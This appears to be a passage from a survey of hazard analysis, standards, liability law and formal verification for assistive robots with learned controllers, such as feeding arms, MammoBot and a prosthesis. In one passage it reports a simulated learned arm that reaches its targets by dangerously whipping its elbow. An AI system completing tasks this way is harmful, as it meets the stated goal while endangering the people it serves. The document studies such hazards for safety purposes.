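The team then asks when each control action would be unsafe. It considers four possibilities: someone fails to take the action when it is needed, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the user coughs and the arm pauses. The carer, who is helping someone else across the room, presses "resume" while the user is still clearing her throat.

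Next, the team looks for reasons a sensible person would do this. Perhaps the screen shows "Ready", meaning the motors and sensors are working, and the carer thinks it means the user is ready. Perhaps the manual says that the arm pauses for a cough, and the carer assumes that the arm also checks whether the coughing has ended.

Finally, the team turns these causes into constraints on the design. After a pause, the arm must not approach until the user has pressed her own switch, and the screen must show what the arm has and has not checked. Engineers can test the first constraint by pressing "resume" before the user has pressed her switch and seeing whether the spoon stays still.

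SHARD would probably miss this hazard if the team applied it only to the robot's steps, because the arm receives a valid command and carries it out promptly, with the right force and in the right place. An alert analyst could find the hazard by adding the carer's command to the diagram as a step and applying "early" to it, but SHARD would not prompt anyone to ask why the carer misread the screen.

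### A robot that supports patients during mammography

Stefanakos and colleagues used both methods on MammoBot, a two-armed robot for breast X-rays. Some wheelchair users and other people with weak upper bodies can't hold the strenuous positions that mammography requires, and staff can't hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot supports the patient under her own arms. Each robot arm has a force sensor at the wrist, and thermal cameras track her posture without taking a recognisable picture of her. The robot is still a research prototype, which the team has tried on a 50-kilogram mannequin and one of its own researchers.

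A radiographer on the team first mapped the existing screening procedure, and roboticists explained which tasks the arms could safely take over. Radiologists and people with lived experience also contributed. Representatives of the Spinal Injuries Association, a UK charity, described the physical and psychological difficulties of getting into position. The team used what they said to design comfort checks and points at which the patient can report discomfort.

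The resulting process model is a diagram with eight steps. The robot starts up, identifies which X-ray view comes next, detects the patient's posture, plans a path for its arms, moves them and makes fine adjustments. The radiographer then takes the X-ray, and the robot releases the patient. Ten yes-or-no checks, such as "Patient OK?" and "Trajectory valid?", determine whether the procedure continues.

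Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts went through the 18 steps and checks with the SHARD guide words. The paper does not list patients or their representatives in this group. The group left out guide words that added nothing, such as "late" for a purely logical check, where a late answer amounts to a missing one. They rated 33 of the 77 deviations in their table as high hazards, meaning that these could plausibly lead to patient harm, unsafe movement, unintended radiation or operation outside safety limits.

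The team applied STPA only to human actions, because they had already analysed the machine with SHARD. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients and rated 19 as high hazards. A radiographer might accept the detected posture before the patient has settled, or approve a path without checking its safety margins. A patient might not report discomfort, or might move before the arms have returned to their resting position. The team also listed seven errors that could occur at any step, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much. Training would do little to prevent patients' errors, because each patient uses the robot only once every three years.

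Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards came from timing mismatches, premature actions and misread system states rather than broken parts. They rated seven of the 12 "early" deviations as high, including taking an X-ray before the patient and the arms are still. Of the 14 "late" deviations, they rated ten as annoyances and only two as high: noticing a fault late and responding late to a request to stop.

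The evidence supports "many" but not "most". Wrong values produced more high ratings than any other guide word (nine out of 15), and their listed causes include corrupt memory and calibration errors. The STPA results can't help decide between "many" and "most", because an analysis restricted to human actions can't identify faults such as a broken motor.

Before the analysis, the robot had 19 requirements: nine for its functions, seven for safety and three for its interaction with people. The team tightened all 19 and added eight more. These four show the kind of change it made:

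| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under one second | Respond only when start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready; the one-second limit applies from then |
| Help the patient hold the required posture to within 5 millimetres | Do this only after her posture has been stable for a minimum time, and pause if it becomes unstable |
| Detect fatigue or discomfort | Check her wellbeing before each X-ray and each major move, with the radiographer's confirmation and, where possible, her agreement |
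| Allow an immediate pause or stop | Send stop requests to the whole system through a priority channel that nobody can bypass and that does not depend on the state of the user interface |

The change to the first requirement shows how an ordinary performance target can create a hazard. A robot that always obeyed within a second would also obey a command that came too soon. One new requirement prevents a single press from starting a safety-critical action. Another keeps the X-ray locked until four conditions hold at once: the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms.

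Some of the new requirements still need work. One calls for a "minimum stabilisation period" without saying how long it should be. Another makes the robot adopt a low-force, low-rigidity posture after any fault or interruption, before anyone steps in. Yet the team's SHARD analysis rates an unintended release as a high hazard, because the patient may still be relying on the arms. Designers would have to reconcile the two for a patient who needs the robot because she cannot hold herself up. Stefanakos and colleagues regard their results as a starting point for further design and testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe. They based the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, and have yet to test whether the new requirements prevent harm.

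The paper describes MammoBot as embodied AI but does not identify any part of it as learned. Most of the checks would suit a learned controller equally well, since "Is the patient ready?" and "Are the arms still?" do not depend on how the system generates the arms' movements. The exception is the path check, in which the radiographer reviews MammoBot's whole planned path before the arms move. A learned controller like the one in the hip exoskeleton outputs one command at a time, so there is no complete path to review in advance.

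### A dressing robot and a walking aid

Five years earlier, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, used the same two methods on a two-armed Baxter robot that helps people into jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. They used SHARD to find 105 hazards from robot errors and STPA to find 41 from user errors. One researcher did the analysis and another judged how well the methods had worked, a sensible precaution against bias in assessing one's own work.

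Delgado Bellamy and colleagues write that the methods identified many hazards correctly but could miss the timing of shared actions, the behaviour of relatives and pets, and long-term effects. For example, a robot that helps too often could make its user dependent on it, although each act of help is harmless. They propose adding the guide word "periodically" to SHARD to prompt questions about repetition, and having healthcare experts judge the answers.

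Their doubts about timing seem to conflict with the MammoBot study, where timing was one of the most prominent findings. The diagrams may explain part of the difference. The flowchart for the dressing task was based on the user following the expected sequence, while MammoBot's included checks for whether the patient was ready or had asked to interrupt. An analyst is more likely to consider what happens if the patient isn't ready if the diagram already includes that check.

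Delgado Bellamy and colleagues also criticise the emergency stop, which regulations often recommend for avoiding collisions. Stopping partway through dressing someone could injure them, much like the halted lifts described earlier. A hazard table that lists "emergency stop" as a safeguard therefore needs another row that treats the stop itself as the deviation.

The dressing robot was required to be able to learn dressing motions, both in a special learning mode and during use. As it learns, the flowchart can stay the same, with the robot still detecting the garment, grasping it and holding it in position, but the movements within each box can change. A hazard list drawn up from the boxes before delivery would not show these changes.

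Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, takes more of its structure from UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard set of diagrams for designing software. It has guide words for three types of diagram: use cases, which state the conditions that hold before, during and after a task; sequence diagrams, which show the messages and physical contacts between person and robot; and state machines, which show how the robot switches between modes.

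His main example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. An engineered state machine governed its modes, although the design also included a way to learn patient profiles. One condition for the standing task is that the robot is in front of the patient. The guide word "no" negates this condition, so the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. Another condition is that the battery holds enough charge to help the patient up and down again. With "no", the robot starts to lift the patient and then stops partway. This led to a recommendation to calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand. The standing task has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations.

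In an earlier preliminary analysis, a safety analyst and robotics experts had found six hazards in a workshop. HAZOP-UML found all six and another ten, including a patient who falls without triggering an alarm and a robot that gets in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The gain is substantial, although Guiochet's own laboratory developed the method and carried out the study. He reports that each of his three studies took less than half a month of one person's work, and that engineers learned the method in a few days. However, *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) describes HAZOP-UML as demanding in practice because of the diagrams it needs.

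### What users and carers add

A feeding arm could stay within every limit in the SHARD table and still treat its user in a way she finds degrading. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) adapt guide words to find such ethical hazards. They look for departures from what the user expects, rather than from what the designer intended, as in HAZOP and SHARD. A typical question is "What if the robot did this earlier than the user expects?" People can answer that without understanding the software. The method first produces plain descriptions or stories about the robot to help them.

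Menon and colleagues tried the ethical guide words in two workshops, one with five university researchers and one with 13 school pupils aged 13 to 17. Both groups considered a robot that reminds people to take medication, offers a video call when they seem lonely, and coaches them through stretching exercises. They suggested that a user might see the robot as an authority figure, or forget having agreed to be monitored. Someone who relied on the exercise coach might stop noticing when their body needed to move. Users might also believe that the robot was monitoring them when it wasn't. This is a form of deception, and it could also cause physical harm, for instance if someone fell and waited for help that the robot hadn't called.

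Neither group was much like the frail people who would use such a robot, so the workshops show that people outside engineering can help identify hazards, but they don't show which hazards care-home residents would name. Menon, Rainer and colleagues also warn of harm to human dignity in *EHAZOP*, an earlier paper on the method.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, went to a care home and recruited five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders to discuss a robot that reminds residents about therapy, walks with them to the room and hands them over to the therapist. The discussions brought out calmness and collaboration, two values that earlier research had largely neglected. Calmness was on one of the 14 cards the researchers offered as prompts, but collaboration was not. If an engineer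 specified only that the resident arrive on time, a robot could meet that requirement by hurrying her down the corridor, which would upset her and perhaps make her more likely to fall.

Different groups can also disagree about what counts as a harm. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, whereas carers saw observation as part of their duty. The designers responded with software that analyses joint movements without storing the camera images. A team that consulted only one of these groups might have missed the conflict.

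### What guide words miss in a learned controller

A guide word describes a departure from a stated intention, so analysts can apply one only where an intention has been stated. A designer can state "Bring the spoon to her lips when she is ready" as easily for a learned arm as for a programmed one. But nobody has specified where a learned arm's elbow should be halfway to the mouth, so there is no intended elbow path to which a guide word can be applied.

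The simulated arm described earlier reached its targets by whipping its elbow round to swing the whole robot. In SHARD's terms, the service was to reach the target, which the arm did. An analyst could go through all five guide words and find nothing wrong, unless they thought to treat the elbow's speed as part of "value". Learned controllers are prone to completing tasks in dangerous ways, and guide words are much worse at finding these hazards than at finding ways a controller could fail to complete its task.

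SHARD also works best when a robot consists of parts that pass each other meaningful information. For example, MammoBot's posture estimate goes to its path planner, so the team could ask what would happen if the estimate were wrong or late. The exoskeleton's network turns its readings into motor commands with no such step in between. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) also note that the opacity of neural networks hampers safety analysis. Analysts can still apply the guide words to the readings the network receives and the commands it sends.

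Stefanakos and colleagues warn that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design the team analysed. Programmers can write code to match the design, although they make mistakes. Training optimises a learned controller for a high score rather than for a match with the design, so the team has to test whether the controller matches it, and test again after any further training.

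Guiochet acknowledges that his diagrams do not explicitly include environmental conditions such as light level, which might change both the deviations and their consequences. This gap is larger for a learned controller that uses a camera, because dim light may be a distribution shift that affects every step at once.

### Who does the analysis, and when the list is finished

Guiochet writes that the success of a HAZOP study depends greatly on the analyst's ability, and his figures seem to support this. He reports results for three robots, each with a different main analyst. The analysts considered possible deviations from the use cases and sequence diagrams, and found a meaningful interpretation for 45% of 1,694 deviations for the first robot, 30% of 993 for the second and 6% of 2,520 for the third. The first and third robots were both mobile arms that worked near people in factories, so differences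 between the robots probably don't explain the whole gap. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better analysis, since the analyst with 6% produced the longest list of hazards, with 28.

Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Based on these three projects, Guiochet considers his guide words sufficient to find all the major hazards, but he accepts that no single technique finds every hazard.

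Teams could try to estimate how many hazards they have missed in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by comparing two separate catches. If two independent teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimate is 25. Together they have found 23, so about two are missing. But the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams consist of engineers, they will tend to overlook the same things, and the large overlap between their lists will make the estimate too low. For MIRAS, the longer list contained the whole of the shorter one, so the formula gives $6 \times 16 / 6 = 16$, which means no hazards are missing. The result would be the same whenever one list contained the other, however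 many hazards both teams had missed.

Hazard analysis also gives little information about how often each harm will occur. Woodman and colleagues combined the severity of each hazard with its expected frequency, but had to rely on judgement and experience to do so. They note that the frequency quickly becomes harder to identify as the robot's surroundings become more complex. Guiochet writes that this information is usually too complex or impossible to obtain. A team can therefore use a hazard table to decide which failures to look for in tests, but not to predict how many will occur.

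### Setting limits without knowing the controller's rules

The lack of a stated intention for each movement matters less for safeguards such as the speed cap described earlier. To choose the cap, the team can work backwards from the harm. Suppose that the user may turn her head at any moment, and that the spoon must then stop within a distance $d$. If the robot takes a time $t$ to notice the turn and start braking, and then slows down at a rate $a$, its speed $v$ must satisfy

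$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

With a stopping distance of 1 centimetre, a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 7 centimetres a second. If the delay doubles, the limit falls to about 4.5 centimetres a second. Retraining or replacing the controller does not change the limit, as long as the delay and the brakes stay the same.

The calculation assumes that only the spoon moves, so a user who leans towards it would need a lower limit. The team also has to decide how far the spoon can safely travel after she turns, and that decision needs carers and clinicians as much as engineers.

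Woodman and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated mobile robot. They used hazard analysis to derive safety constraints, and a separate safety layer prevented the control software from breaking them. When they introduced faults into a controller, the layer consistently detected and handled them. They did not test a learned controller, but a layer that checks commands can treat an unsafe command the same way whether it comes from a programming fault or from training.

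Another advantage of limits on force, speed and waiting time is that the robot can check them with simple sensors and a clock. Conditions such as "her posture is stable" or "she has swallowed" are harder to check. The robot may need another learned system to recognise them, and that system can be wrong about an unusual user for the same reasons as the controller. A timer can make the feeding arm wait ten seconds after a cough, but the user may still be coughing then, so the arm should also wait for her to press the switch.

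## What standards and law require a maker to foresee

Safety law requires the maker of a feeding arm to predict how people will use the arm, but not every movement it will make. Separate rules cover machines whose behaviour can change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Talking with food in the mouth would qualify, as would pressing "resume" without looking up. Sharing one arm among four care home residents probably would too, even if the manual forbids it.

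The standard is objective, so a maker who never thought about sharing has no excuse if a careful maker would have considered it. The word "readily" limits the duty, and the maker need not anticipate, for example, a visitor taping a kitchen knife to the spoon.

### ISO 12100 and its supplement on machine learning

ISO 12100, the general international standard for assessing the risks of machinery, dates from 2010 and uses almost the same definition. The maker sets the limits of the machine (who will use it, for what, where and for how long), identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them, and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard lists kinds of behaviour to consider, including reflexes when something goes wrong, carelessness, taking the easiest route through a task, and the behaviour of children and disabled people.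 Disabled users are a special case on a factory floor but the usual case for a feeding arm.

ISO 12100 also requires the maker to first try to design a hazard out, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. For example, if a minimum pause between spoonfuls would prevent choking, the maker of a feeding robot must build in that pause rather than rely on a warning in the manual.

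ISO 12100 contains no pass mark and no tests for learned controllers. A 2021 supplement, ISO/TR 22100-5, explains how to include machine learning in the risk assessment, but only for machines designed to act within specified limits. It excludes machines that may learn to act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, and it does not cover learned systems that perform safety functions. Both documents are voluntary, although makers commonly use ISO 12100 to show that they meet the law.

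### Personal care robots and robots that balance

ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, is more specific. It requires that wrong decisions by an autonomous robot not create an unacceptable risk. The maker can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. The second option suits a learned controller because it includes the caps on speed and force described earlier. To verify the robot, the maker uses methods such as inspection, measurement, practical tests, observation of the robot in operation and examination of the software, though examining the software is of little use for a trained network.

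ISO registered the final draft of a revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026, so the 2014 edition was still current then. The revision extends the scope to professional and commercial robots, sets requirements for physical contact with people, and adds material on functional safety (the reliability of the systems that keep a machine safe). ISO's summary does not mention learned control. The new edition will not cover medical applications, so it may exclude some feeding arms.

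Humanoids raise a further problem because they fall over without power. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. Cutting the power usually makes an ordinary robot arm safer, but it might make a humanoid collapse onto the person it is helping.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the first ISO standard for such machines, was a committee draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. The draft covers foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out exoskeletons, household robots and rehabilitation robots, and directs makers of non-industrial robots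 to other standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that helps people out of bed will therefore still have no dedicated standard when this one is finished.

BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, extends risk assessment to ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on a robot. Because it is guidance, a maker can't be certified against it as they can against a standard that sets requirements.

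### Self-evolving behaviour in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it mainly concerns products. A feeding arm may also be a medical device under European law, because that category includes products that compensate for a disability. If it is, medical device law applies, but the arm must still meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in medical device law.

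Under the Regulation, the maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are "foreseeable at the time of placing the machinery" on the market "as an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. Both conditions narrow the duty. If the maker intends the arm to learn how long a user takes to swallow, the assessment must cover the risk that it learns too short a pause. This requirement does not cover a habit that nobody intended or could have foreseen at the time of sale.

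It may still breach other requirements. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also not change its own settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. These provisions do not mention the maker's intent, but they apply only in conditions that the maker foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations. The Regulation also allows for the possibility that the state of the art may not let a maker meet every objective in full, in which case the design must come as close as possible.

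Several of the general requirements suit a feeding arm well. Makers must avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, and must allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. A standing aid could therefore lower its user gently into the chair when someone presses the button, which would avoid the abandoned lifts described earlier.

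The Regulation has 38 definitions, but none for "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only machines that continue learning after sale, or broadly, to include any controller produced by machine learning, even if its weights are fixed. Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate over the term and favours a wider reading than many engineers would expect.

For most machines, the maker can carry out the conformity assessment alone. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must take part for six categories of product, including safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A network that halts the spoon when it recognises coughing performs a safety function, though the network that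 chooses the spoon's path may not. The requirement gives makers a reason to build the arm's protective stops from simple, fixed rules.

For products adapted to individual users, the maker must give the independent body specimens that represent "the range of different users". If an arm has adapted itself, the maker might need to submit it in several states, for example after a month with a slow eater and after a month with someone who has a tremor. The certificate is valid for at most five years.

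The Regulation is much more precise about mechanical loads than about learned behaviour. Lifting machinery, which seems to include a robot that raises a person from a chair, must generally pass a static test at 1.25 times its maximum load (1.5 times if operated by hand) and a dynamic test at 1.1 times. The Regulation sets no comparable figure for learned controllers, such as the number of meals one must complete without an injury.

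### What the AI omnibus changed

The European AI Act would have imposed its own duties on high-risk AI in machines, in addition to those in the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and removed that overlap. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the European Commission must add the high-risk requirements for machines to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. That regulation's start date of January 2027 and its existing safety requirements still stand. Until specific standards appear, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

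European legislators disagreed about this change. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products because they already faced heavy oversight. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the consumer organisation BEUC warned of "dangerous loopholes", while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption but complained that medical device makers would still face overlapping duties. Whether BEUC is right about machines depends largely on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

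### Liability for products that continue to learn

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 governs who pays after an injury, whereas the Machinery Regulation covers what a maker does before sale. The Directive applies to products, explicitly including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured user must show damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not show that the maker was careless.

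Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a robot arm that learned to move faster would therefore have a poor defence in claiming that it could not have predicted this.

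Makers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The test covers knowledge available after the sale too, for as long as the maker controls the product, for example through updates. The defence looks weak for a frozen network, because anyone who had fed it the reading that caused the accident could have seen the faulty command. The maker might reply that nobody could have known to try that reading, and courts have not yet settled the point.

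### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

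The guidance covers updates that the maker installs on every device and automatic changes that differ between devices, such as those in an arm that adapts to each user. The maker of such an arm would have to list what may change, state which tests each change must pass and explain what happens if a change fails.

A maker submits a change control plan as part of an application for marketing authorisation, which some products don't need. US rules place simple eating aids in the lowest-risk class and generally exempt them from review before sale. A powered arm that learns may differ too much from those aids to be exempt, but its maker would have to settle that with the FDA before a change control plan became relevant.

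### A frozen arm and an adaptive arm

Suppose a maker sells two versions of the same feeding arm. One has fixed weights. The other adjusts to its user over the first few weeks and continues to adjust as her illness progresses. The documents they need overlap heavily:

| | Frozen at sale | Adapts to its user |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (EU) | Hazards for all intended users, including predictable misuse such as sharing | The same, plus hazards from every intended change |
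| Technical file (EU) | Design, protective measures, remaining risks and test results; for safety operations that depend on sensors, the system's limitations, data and validation where appropriate | The same, plus the defined task and movement space and evidence that learning can't cross it |
| Records after sale (EU) | Versions of safety software and interventions, for five years | The same, plus data on safety-related decisions by software, for one year |
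| Change control plan (US, if the arm needs authorisation) | Useful for planned updates | Automatic changes, their tests and their effects |

On the broad reading of "self-evolving", the frozen arm would need some of the entries in the right-hand column too.

The one-year record required by the Machinery Regulation may be too short to protect the maker. Under the liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker does not. An adaptive arm's weights on the day of an accident may no longer exist a month later, so a careful maker would save copies regularly and keep them for longer than the regulation requires.

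Whether the maker can write this file depends on how the arm adapts. Suppose the arm may change only four settings: the pause between spoonfuls, the approach speed, the angle of the spoon and its sideways position. If each has a lowest and a highest value, there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations of extremes, and a laboratory can test them all. The testers would also need some intermediate values, because the worst case might lie between the extremes, for instance at a speed that matches the user's tremor.

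If the arm were allowed to change every weight in a network the size of the hip exoskeleton's, which has about 10,800 weights, there would be $2^{10{,}800}$ combinations of lowest and highest values, too many to test. Even with a limit on each weight, the maker would know little about how the spoon could move. The maker would have to limit the arm's speed, force and reach instead, and show that those limits hold whatever the network learns.

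### Whether the law demands foresight that nobody has

If Matthias is right that nobody can predict a learning machine, these duties seem impossible to fulfil. To obey the ban on hazardous changes to the machine's own rules, for example, a maker seemingly has to know which changes are hazardous, and therefore what the changed controller will do with a real person. The Regulation also requires that errors in the control logic never lead to hazardous situations, which no maker can promise for a camera system that has to recognise every open mouth.

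Defenders of the rules can answer that a maker can forbid changes without predicting the effect of each. For example, the arm with four adjustable settings complies by rejecting any value outside the tested range. The Regulation calls for a "defined" space and an "intended" evolution, the FDA asks for a list of modifications, and the ISO supplement covers only learning within specified limits. Under all three, the maker must limit open-ended learning before sale.

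This reading fits the wording better than the claim that makers must foresee everything, and liability law does not depend on foresight. The directive avoids Matthias's responsibility gap by making the maker pay, much as an insurer would, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. However, compensation cannot undo an injury such as choking.

The critics are still right that the permitted range itself can be unsafe. A maker can document the limits of four settings perfectly but test them only with people who swallow normally. The file would then not show that a permitted ten-second pause is too short for a user with a swallowing disorder. A court would probably call that risk foreseeable, since difficulty swallowing is common among people who need help to eat. A rare interaction between one user's tremor and a speed that the arm learned from her would be harder to call foreseeable.

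## Mathematical proofs and run-time limits

Engineers can cap a robot's commands from outside, and they can sometimes also prove properties of the learned controller itself, for example that it will never output a command above a certain size. Each proof depends on assumptions, and when a robot touches people, the doubtful assumptions are usually about the person.

### Bounding a network's output

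A test tries one set of sensor readings, whereas an output bound covers a whole range of them at once. Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a sensor reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output, the motor command $u$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad u = 2h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the motor is safe for commands up to 2.5. The quickest check, called interval arithmetic, bounds each unit separately. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ are at most 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are too. This gives an upper bound of $2 + 1 = 3$ on the command, which is too high to certify that it stays within 2.5.

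The command never exceeds 2. The first unit reaches 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the second unit is then 0. The second reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the first is then 0. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 3 because it adds two worst cases that cannot happen together. That bound is correct but too loose for an engineer to determine whether the network is safe.

Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bound. If $x_2$ is between 0 and 0.5, then $h_1 \le 1$ and $h_2 \le 0.5$, so $u \le 2.5$. If $x_2$ is between 0.5 and 1, then $h_1 \le 0.5$ and $h_2 \le 1$, so $u \le 2$. One cut is just enough to certify the limit, and $k$ equal slices of $x_2$ give a bound of $2 + 1/k$. The amount of computation depends on the number of inputs. Cutting each of the hip exoskeleton's 18 readings into ten slices would produce $10^{18}$ boxes to check, so practical methods cut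 only where the bound is still too loose.

Another approach is to replace each unit with a straight line that lies on or above it. When $z$ is between $-1$ and 1, $\max(0, z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$, which gives

$$u \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1) + \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = 1 + 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2 \le 2.5$$

This also certifies the limit without any cuts, because the lines preserve the two units' dependence on the same inputs. It takes little computation even for large networks, but each line adds some slack, which can build up from layer to layer.

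Only a case-by-case check gives the exact answer. Each unit is either on (above zero) or off, so this network has four cases, and within each case $u$ is a simple sum. With both units on, $u = 3x_1 - x_2 - 1$, which is at most 2. The maximum is also at most 2 with only the first on, and at most 1 and 0 in the other two cases. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ cases, so a network with 192 such units, as many as the exoskeleton's controller has, could have about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Solvers can discard most cases without checking each one, but the time they need can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

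A bound on the controller's output requires no model of the person beyond the range of sensor readings she can produce. But it gives little assurance of her safety, because a small command repeated for two seconds can still push a spoon too far into her mouth. To bound the outcome, engineers must also model the physical system that the controller acts on. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) does this for spacecraft. It puts the trained network into the equations of motion and uses polynomials to approximate all the trajectories from a range of starting states. It splits the range wherever the polynomials become inaccurate, then bounds the results with an allowance for the remaining error. The method needs smooth equations, but contact between a spoon and a lip starts abruptly, and no available model of a care home resident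 is nearly as accurate as the equations for an orbit.

### Repairing a network that breaks its limits

When a network fails a check, the engineer needs to change it. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) changed the weights of a controller for a powered ankle prosthesis. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units. It took the angles and turning speeds of the upper and lower leg over a short window and returned an ankle angle. It had learned to imitate recordings of one healthy person walking without a prosthesis.

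The researchers set three kinds of limit. The ankle angle had to stay within a fixed range, which was $-14$ to 24 degrees in the walking tests. Consecutive commands could differ by at most 2 degrees. (The paper labels this limit in degrees per second, but its formula uses the difference between consecutive commands.) The ankle also had to avoid certain angles when the thigh was in a certain position, as a doctor might require for a patient at risk of joint damage.

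The repair adjusts one layer and leaves the others alone. It solves

$$\min \ \sum_{n} \lVert y_n - t_n \rVert^2 + \delta$$

where $y_n$ is the network's output for sample $n$, $t_n$ is the output in the training data, and $\delta$ is the largest change to any weight. The solver must also satisfy the safety limit exactly for every sample chosen for repair. So the new network stays as close to the demonstrated walking as the limit allows.

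For each sample, the solver determines whether each hidden unit is on or off, as in the case-by-case check. With 150 samples and a layer of 32 units, that makes 4,800 yes-or-no variables. These repairs took about two to eight minutes on average. Majd and colleagues also repaired a network with 256 units per layer using 1,000 samples. They stopped the solver after ten hours, when it had found a solution that worked but might not have been the best.

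They then tested the repaired networks on 2,000 samples that the solver had not used. In the table, "fixed" is the share of test readings that were outside the limit before the repair and within it afterwards, and "newly broken" is the share that were within the limit before and outside it afterwards. They compared the repaired networks with one retrained from scratch on data in which they had corrected the unsafe examples by hand.

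| Limit | Repair: fixed | Repair: newly broken | Retraining: fixed | Retraining: newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of ankle angles | 99% | 0.09% | 98% | 0.65% |
| Change between commands | 98% | 0.19% | 98% | 0.28% |
| Forbidden combinations of angles | 93% | 0.11% | 76% | 0.12% |

For the two simpler limits, retraining did almost as well as repair. A clamp after the network would do better than either, because it would enforce those limits for every input. Repair is worthwhile mainly for the third limit, where the safe angles depend on what the leg is doing.

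The same healthy person then walked for ten minutes on the prosthesis, which was attached below a rigid shell around the lower leg. The extra weight made the gait slower and less even than in the training data, but the repaired controllers still stayed within the first two limits. The third limit was tested only on recorded data.

The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than these results. It covers only the samples used for the repair, so the 7% of violations left in the last row do not contradict it. Majd and colleagues also describe a loop in which a verifier searches a whole range of inputs for violations and sends each one back for repair. If the loop ends, the limit holds throughout the range, but the loop is not guaranteed to end. The guarantee represents the human only through the samples, which came from a person with two healthy legs.

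Limiting the ankle's angle does not directly limit what the wearer feels. In a follow-up, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), Majd, Clark and colleagues trained a second network to predict leg movement and pressure under the heel up to 30 time steps ahead. They then adjusted the controller until the predicted pressure stayed below 50 newtons per square centimetre on all training samples. This version uses penalties and ordinary gradient training, so it can change every layer.

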